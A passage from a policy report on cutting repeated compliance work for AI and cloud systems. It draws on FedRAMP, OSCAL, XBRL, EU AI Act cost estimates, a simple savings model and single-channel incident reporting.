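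Cloud security is not purely a matter of settings either. Another indicator from Phase 1 asked providers to design systems "to minimize the attack surface", and no program can read from a configuration file whether a design has done so. In the other direction, some AI duties are very close to FedRAMP's automatic checks:

- whether the system keeps its logs for at least six months, as Article 19 of the AI Act requires
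- which version of the model is running, and with what cut-off score
- who can copy the files that contain a frontier model's weights
- whether the filters on a chatbot's input and output are switched on

An AI developer could adopt FedRAMP's approach to these checks almost unchanged. The lessons about stated failure criteria and consistent schemas still apply to properties that need a test, such as fairness or resistance to misuse. How deeply to test would be less certain, because someone assessing an AI system also has to decide how many prompts to use, how many attempts to allow for each, and how hard to try to get past the safeguards.

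FedRAMP also has an advantage that no AI authority currently shares, because it writes the rules, receives the packages and can keep a product off the list that federal agencies buy from. The credit company assesses its own model under the AI Act and doesn't have to submit a package to any comparable office before selling the model. Its banks could ask for structured evidence in their contracts, but each might ask for a different schema.

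Each agency still has to decide, for its own system, whether to accept the risk of using a FedRAMP-certified service, using the common package as evidence. FedRAMP changed its terminology in 2026 partly because many people believed that its "authorisation" meant the whole government had accepted that risk.

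## How much repeated compliance work could be removed

FedRAMP's pilots made some reviews faster, but nobody measured how many hours providers saved. For the AI Act, there are only cost estimates, most of them made before the law's text was final. They are still useful for showing where compliance money would be spent, and therefore where reusing evidence could save it.

### Estimates of what the AI Act costs

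According to an October 2026 press article, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the European Commission expects compliance to cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for each high-risk system that already falls under product-safety and quality-management rules. Mills doesn't name a study, so a reader can't tell which tasks the range includes or what wage it is based on. The range would also be a poor guide for the credit company, because product-safety law doesn't cover a credit-scoring model.

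The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal for the 2026 amendments, repeats a lower estimate from the Commission's original impact assessment of about €8,000 per high-risk system for documentation, traceability and the provision of information combined. Structured files affect this part of the burden most directly. The impact assessment used an hourly wage of €32, and Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, points out that industry representatives had called this too low. If the €8,000 is all staff time, it pays for 250 hours, which would cost €15,000 at €60 an hour.

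A quality management system costs far more. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the cost study behind the impact assessment, puts a completely new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance (*Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act*, 2021). The Commission left this cost out of its own assessment. Its staff told ITIF that most companies making AI already had such a system, so including the cost would be "misleading" (*The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, 2021).

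Even the lowest of these set-up costs is 24 times the €8,000 for paperwork, so a company that can adapt an existing quality system will save much more than one that only avoids typing the same figures twice. The credit company could adapt parts of its ISO/IEC 42001 management system, although the Commission did not accept that standard as a substitute for the Act's requirements.

Some of the larger figures in the debate come from misreading the CEPS study. Marino and Lane's 17 per cent is one of the study's estimates, but CEPS explains that it applies only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies that meet none of the requirements already. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, appears to have multiplied it by all investment in AI to get a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. If 10 per cent of systems are high-risk, as CEPS assumed, the total is about €3 billion before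 subtracting what companies would spend anyway. A figure very similar to the larger one still appears in the title of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which lists the 2021 study among its references.

The same happened with the quality system. CEPS's highest estimate of the set-up cost, plus one year of maintenance, comes to €401,400, and the Center for Data Innovation reported costs of "up to €400,000". Voss later gave €400,000 as the minimum.

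The Commission's more recent calculations need checking too. It expects the high-risk duties to cost providers €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification, if harmonised standards are available. Without standards, it adds 34 per cent. That percentage comes from a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early:

| Expected increase without standards | Share of respondents | Contribution to the average |
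|---|---|---|
| More than 80 per cent (counted as 80) | 20% | 16.0 points |
| 50 to 80 per cent (midpoint 65) | 13.33% | 8.7 points |
| 20 to 50 per cent (midpoint 35) | 26.67% | 9.3 points |
| Could not say | 40% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 34 points |

The Commission doesn't show this calculation, but the calculation reproduces the 34 per cent figure exactly. If the Commission used this method, it counted everyone who couldn't answer as expecting no increase. Among those who did answer, the average is about 57 per cent.

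Another calculation seems to omit a step. The Commission expects simpler documentation to save €2,000 per system for small mid-caps, which are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. It estimates that 1,250 companies will save €2.5 million in total. But it also states that there are 38,000 small mid-caps, that 41 per cent of them use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that about a tenth of those developers fall under the Act's requirements. Multiplying these figures gives about 520 companies and a saving of roughly €1 million. Leaving out the 41 per cent gives a result close to the published one.

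Compliance costs appear small relative to investment for developers of the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest rules then under discussion would cost 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a general-purpose model. Duplicated reports wouldn't threaten such a developer's finances, but they may take up the time of the few people who understand its dangerous-capability tests.

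### What companies say about overlapping rules

The total cost of compliance doesn't show how much of the work is repeated. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which is based on interviews with companies, found that they struggled most where the AI Act applied alongside other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, more than with the Act itself. Smaller companies often had trouble working out which rules applied to them, and a crosswalk can help only after someone has worked that out.

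American companies have similar complaints about cybersecurity rules. In *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, Geller (2026) reports that representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told GAO about conflicting and redundant rules. The OECD, drawing on an earlier GAO report, mentions repeated assessments that require substantially the same information. The people consulted also recognised that cybersecurity rules reduce risk overall, which makes it harder to dismiss them as opponents of regulation.

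Even the companies find it hard to estimate the hours behind such complaints. In October 2025 the Commission asked businesses what it cost them to report security incidents. The businesses listed several kinds of expense but could not quantify them.

### A simple model of the saving

Without measurements, a model can at least show which unknowns matter most. The one below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

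saving = (n − 1) × c × s × a − m

Here n is the number of regimes, c is the cost of complying with each one separately, s is the share of evidence they have in common, a is the share of that common evidence that the other authorities accept, and m is the cost of building and maintaining the mapping.

Suppose the credit company faces three regimes (the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF), each requiring 100 units of work a year. It must do all the work for the first but can reuse evidence for the other two. If half the evidence is common and 40 per cent of that is acceptable under each of the other two regimes, the company saves 2 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 40 units a year, or 13 per cent of the original 300, before counting the work of mapping. If the mapping takes 30 units to build and 10 a year to maintain, the company breaks even in the first year and saves 30 units a year after that.

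| What changes | Saving before mapping costs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| Five regimes instead of three | 80 |
| Each regime costs 50 instead of 100 | 20 |
| All of the evidence is common, instead of half | 80 |
| Authorities accept all common evidence, instead of 40 per cent | 100 |
| Authorities accept none of it | 0 |

Because the model multiplies the two shares, raising the smaller one has a larger effect than raising the other by the same number of percentage points. Raising acceptance by ten points adds 10 units, while raising the common share by ten points adds 8. If only 20 per cent of the evidence were common and authorities already accepted 80 per cent of that, raising the common share would have the larger effect.

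The model can overstate savings because it assumes that all evidence costs the same. Authorities may accept a cheap organisation chart but require the company to repeat an expensive test. If the accepted evidence costs half as much as the average, the company saves 20 units instead of 40, and a mapping that costs 30 units to build loses money in the first year, even before maintenance.

This example helps test the claim, sometimes made for regulatory technology, that it cuts compliance costs by 40 to 70 per cent. With three regimes, reuse can save at most 200 of the 300 units, or 67 per cent, even if every requirement is identical and every authority accepts all the reused evidence. Saving 40 per cent would require 60 per cent of the evidence in the other two regimes to be both common and accepted, three times the share in the example. A larger saving may be possible because software can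 also speed up work within a single regime, but it matters whether the percentage refers to total costs or to one task. If drafting makes up a fifth of a company's compliance costs, software that cuts drafting time by 70 per cent reduces the total by 14 per cent.

### A common format

Iorga and Nguyen compare OSCAL with the shipping container. Before 1956, when standard container sizes were introduced, each shipment needed custom handling. Similarly, staff now have to restructure security documents by hand before another organisation can use them. Iorga and Nguyen expect a common format to make audits faster, cheaper and more accurate, and to make companies less dependent on a single software supplier. An article in Lawfare suggests that a new regime of cyber regulation could be built around OSCAL and similar innovations.

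The comparison with shipping containers works well for moving evidence but less well for judging it. A crane can lift a container without anyone knowing what is inside, but an assessor has to open the file and decide whether the results of a test on applicants in Ohio apply to applicants in Germany. Containers also needed ports and ships that could handle them, and FedRAMP had trouble getting providers and agencies to adapt to OSCAL at the same time.

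The formula above leaves out some savings that a format can produce without anyone's permission. If copying and reformatting take up 10 of every 100 units, software that fills in all three sets of documents from one record could save up to 20 units, even if each authority still repeats every assessment. In the example, the company would gain the same amount if authorities accepted 60 per cent of the common evidence instead of 40. The format is the better investment where copying is most of the work, as with long supplier questionnaires, while acceptance is the better investment where testing and outside assessment cost the most.

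### Fewer and better aligned rules

Legislators can also remove the second set of requirements. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where few of the Act's articles apply directly. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed this in *AI omnibus* (2026) as the end of double conformity assessment for manufacturers. It put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year.

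That figure seems too high to be a typical amount of duplication. It is about €200,000 more than CEPS's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system from scratch and running it for a year, and a machinery manufacturer will usually have some quality procedures already. The Act had also let manufacturers cover its requirements in the product law's assessment, so the overlap was mainly in what they had to prove and less in how many assessments they went through.

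Medical devices stayed in Section A, which DIGITALEUROPE considers a missed opportunity. For products in that section, the 2026 amendments let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already protects people at least as well, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which systems and requirements this covers. It will have to compare the laws clause by clause, as in a crosswalk, but here a finding of equivalence can remove a legal duty. The European Union also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to AI systems that could harm people's health and safety or damage property, so fewer products should be high-risk.

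In the model, abolishing one of the three regimes saves 100 units, two and a half times as much as the mapping. But half of the evidence that regime required was unique to it. Some of that evidence may have been the only check on a particular harm, though some may have been pointless.

The Internet Security Alliance's *Why Cyber Regulatory Harmonization Won't Work* argues that aligning rules is worthwhile only if they become more effective at improving security. This is a fair concern, since three agencies could agree on the same annual form even if it does nothing for security. But a company that fills in the form once instead of three times still has more time for security work, so the objection is stronger against treating alignment as a substitute for better rules than against alignment itself.

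### Accepting another authority's assessment

When the Commission consulted on the AI Act, companies and business associations often asked for compliance with one law to count under another. Some American states have provided for this in advance. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois can meet certain state duties by following qualifying federal standards, to the extent that these are substantially equivalent. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when the firm wrote, so there was little yet for these provisions to apply to.

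For a duty covered by such a provision, the accepted share in the model rises from 40 per cent to nearly 100. Somebody still has to decide what is "substantially equivalent", and a crosswalk would be good evidence for that decision if it recorded timing, thresholds and missing elements rather than only listing matching clause numbers.

A second assessor sometimes finds what the first one missed, and the model doesn't account for losing that check when assessors accept earlier conclusions. Suppose each assessor overlooks a serious flaw 20 per cent of the time. If three assessors work independently, all of them overlook it in only 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³). If two of them accept the first one's conclusion instead, the figure rises to 20 per cent. A mislabelled column like the one in the German credit data might then go unnoticed.

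Real assessors are less independent than this, particularly if they all read the same file, and three superficial reviews may find less than one thorough review. It would therefore be better not to save all 40 units. A company could use some of them to make the first assessment more thorough, or authorities could accept each other's conclusions as a rule but repeat a small random sample.

### AI that translates between rules

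The newest proposal is to leave the rules unaligned and let AI handle the differences. Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, want to reduce what they call the "harmonization tax", the cost of compliance tasks that do little for security. They blame it on regulations that are duplicative, conflicting, misaligned, overly detailed or burdensome. They conclude that harmonising the rules "has never been less important" because AI can now do much of this work, most of it without the most advanced agents.

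The model partly supports their argument that cheap translation makes the other remedies less valuable. If AI cuts the cost of each of the three regimes from 100 units to 40, the company saves 180 of its 300 units without any change in the law. The mapping then saves only 16 units instead of 40, which may no longer cover the cost of maintaining it.

How much AI can reduce the cost of complying with a regime depends on what that cost covers. AI can rewrite the report on the 0.85 ratio for an ISO auditor in seconds. It can't replace the loan officers in an experiment on whether they notice wrong scores, and it doesn't lower a notified body's fee. If AI can't reduce half of a regime's 100 units but removes 60 per cent of the rest, the cost of each regime falls to 70 units and the company saves 90 units in total, which is still more than twice what the mapping saves.

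Healey and Pearl limit their claim by putting "mostly" in the title and by saying they expect AI to help particularly with duplicative and burdensome rules. Conflicting rules are harder. If a contract requires a company to keep data that the law tells it to delete, AI can point out the conflict, but the company still can't comply with both. They also want industry and policymakers to keep pushing for regulations that reduce risk, since using AI to translate a bad rule doesn't improve it.

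Errors also limit how much work can be removed. Language models have suggested many false links when searching long catalogues, and an automated system could copy a false link into every submission the company makes. Someone has to check the output, and estimates of the work each regime requires should include that checking.

The American military's experience suggests that faster paperwork may not be enough to remove approval delays. Before a defence agency can use new software, an official has to grant it an Authorization to Operate. *Outpaced*, Katherine Carroll's August 2026 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines why this process is still slow after more than a decade of reforms. It attributes the delays to the combined effect of the legal authorities behind the process, the competing incentives of the people involved, and the way decisions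 are governed.

If an official would be blamed for approving software that attackers later broke into, but would get no credit for approving it early, the official would have a reason to ask for another review even if AI could prepare a perfect file overnight. The same may be true of a bank's risk manager who receives the credit company's evidence. Changing who is held responsible for a mistake, or requiring other agencies to accept one agency's approval, would affect that decision more directly than better documents would.

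*AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) responds to falling compliance costs by suggesting that some regulations be made contingent on whether AI tools can reliably complete the compliance work. Legislators could then adopt a demanding rule that takes effect only once compliance is cheap. Someone would have to test the tools against cases with known answers, and no such cases exist where the law does not specify the threshold.

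### What financial reporting adds

Companies have filed structured financial reports for far longer than structured safety evidence. The main format, XBRL (Extensible Business Reporting Language), attaches a tag from a shared dictionary to each item in a company's accounts, such as revenue or debt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring it in 2009, starting with the largest companies.

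XBRL became cheaper to use as filing services competed for customers. In a 2018 survey by the American Institute of CPAs, an accountants' association, small listed companies paid a median of $2,500 a year to have their XBRL filings prepared, 69 per cent less than in 2014. This suggests that OSCAL could also become cheaper. But XBRL filing was an extra requirement, and the companies still had to prepare and audit their accounts, so the lower price doesn't show that XBRL saved them any work.

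A company may create its own tag if no standard one fits, but too many custom tags make reports hard to compare. SEC staff observed in 2014 that the largest companies had reduced their use of custom tags, while smaller ones had not. The problem is likely to be worse for AI evidence, because accounting standards define revenue in detail, while each developer can still choose how to define a fairness ratio. OSCAL also lets every company add properties under its own name.

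Standard Business Reporting takes the idea further. Several public bodies agree on one dictionary, so a company's accounting software can supply all of them. Australia introduced it in 2010 and forecast that businesses would save about A$800 million a year once it was in full use, assuming wide adoption. The Netherlands made the system compulsory for corporate income tax returns in 2013, and large Dutch banks also accept reports in this form when they lend to businesses. A Dutch company can use the same definitions for the tax office and its bank because both agreed to them beforehand. The credit company's banks could do something similar by agreeing on which groups to compare and how to calculate the approval ratio.

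### Filing a report once

A single filing channel is a more modest goal than a single assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single channel for reporting security incidents, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A company may now have to report the same incident under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive and under separate laws on data protection, financial services or critical infrastructure. Under the proposal, it would enter the information once, and the system would pass it to the right authorities.

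The Commission assumed that one report takes 12 hours of staff time and costs about €440, and that the new system would halve this. The estimated saving depends almost entirely on how many incidents companies report:

| | At the 2024 level of reporting | If companies reported every incident |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 1,340 | 188,800 |
| Cost of reporting | €589,600 | €83.1 million |
| Saving for companies | €294,800 | €41.5 million |

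The system would cost €6 million to build. Running it would take eight full-time staff, or €560,000 a year at the €70,000 salary the Commission uses. At the 2024 level of reporting, companies would save only about half that much a year. They would have to file about 2,550 reports a year, nearly twice as many as in 2024, for their savings to match the running cost. Counting national governments' savings strengthens the Commission's case, because its figures imply that they would avoid spending €15 million to build their own systems and about €3.8 million to €7.6 million a year to run them.

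The larger estimate starts from a survey, published by the security company Cloudflare, that implies 1.18 incidents per organisation a year. The Commission multiplied this by the 160,000 organisations it believes fall under more than one of the laws. Not every incident in such a survey is serious enough to report, so €41.5 million is closer to an upper limit on this part of the saving. But €440 may be too low for some companies, because small and medium-sized businesses told the Commission that a report could cost them between €500 and €35,000, including all related expenses.

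Halving the cost is also an assumption. The 12 hours include deciding whether the incident is reportable and under which laws, collecting the facts, and submitting them. A single portal shortens submission and avoids some repeated fact-collecting, but the company's lawyers still have to check the incident against each law's definition. The authorities also keep all their existing powers, so two of them can investigate the same report separately. Even so, businesses strongly supported the idea in consultations, partly because the people who write the reports are often also trying to stop the attack.

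Adding another law to the portal would cost an estimated €500,000. If legislators added the AI Act's serious-incident reports and each report saved €220, it would take about 2,270 reports to recover that amount.

The closest thing to a single filing for AI developers' general safety practices is the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 and publishes the answers. In the first round, 20 organisations answered the same questions, which makes their practices easier to compare. However, the answers are mainly prose, and submitting them doesn't fulfil a developer's duties under the AI Act or a state law. The framework therefore adds a report, although developers can reuse the text elsewhere.

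Authorities could also share the reports they already receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. A state without its own frontier AI law could then read what a developer had submitted to New York, with almost no added burden on the developer. In a state with its own law, the developer would still have to file until that state agreed to treat the shared copy as a filing.
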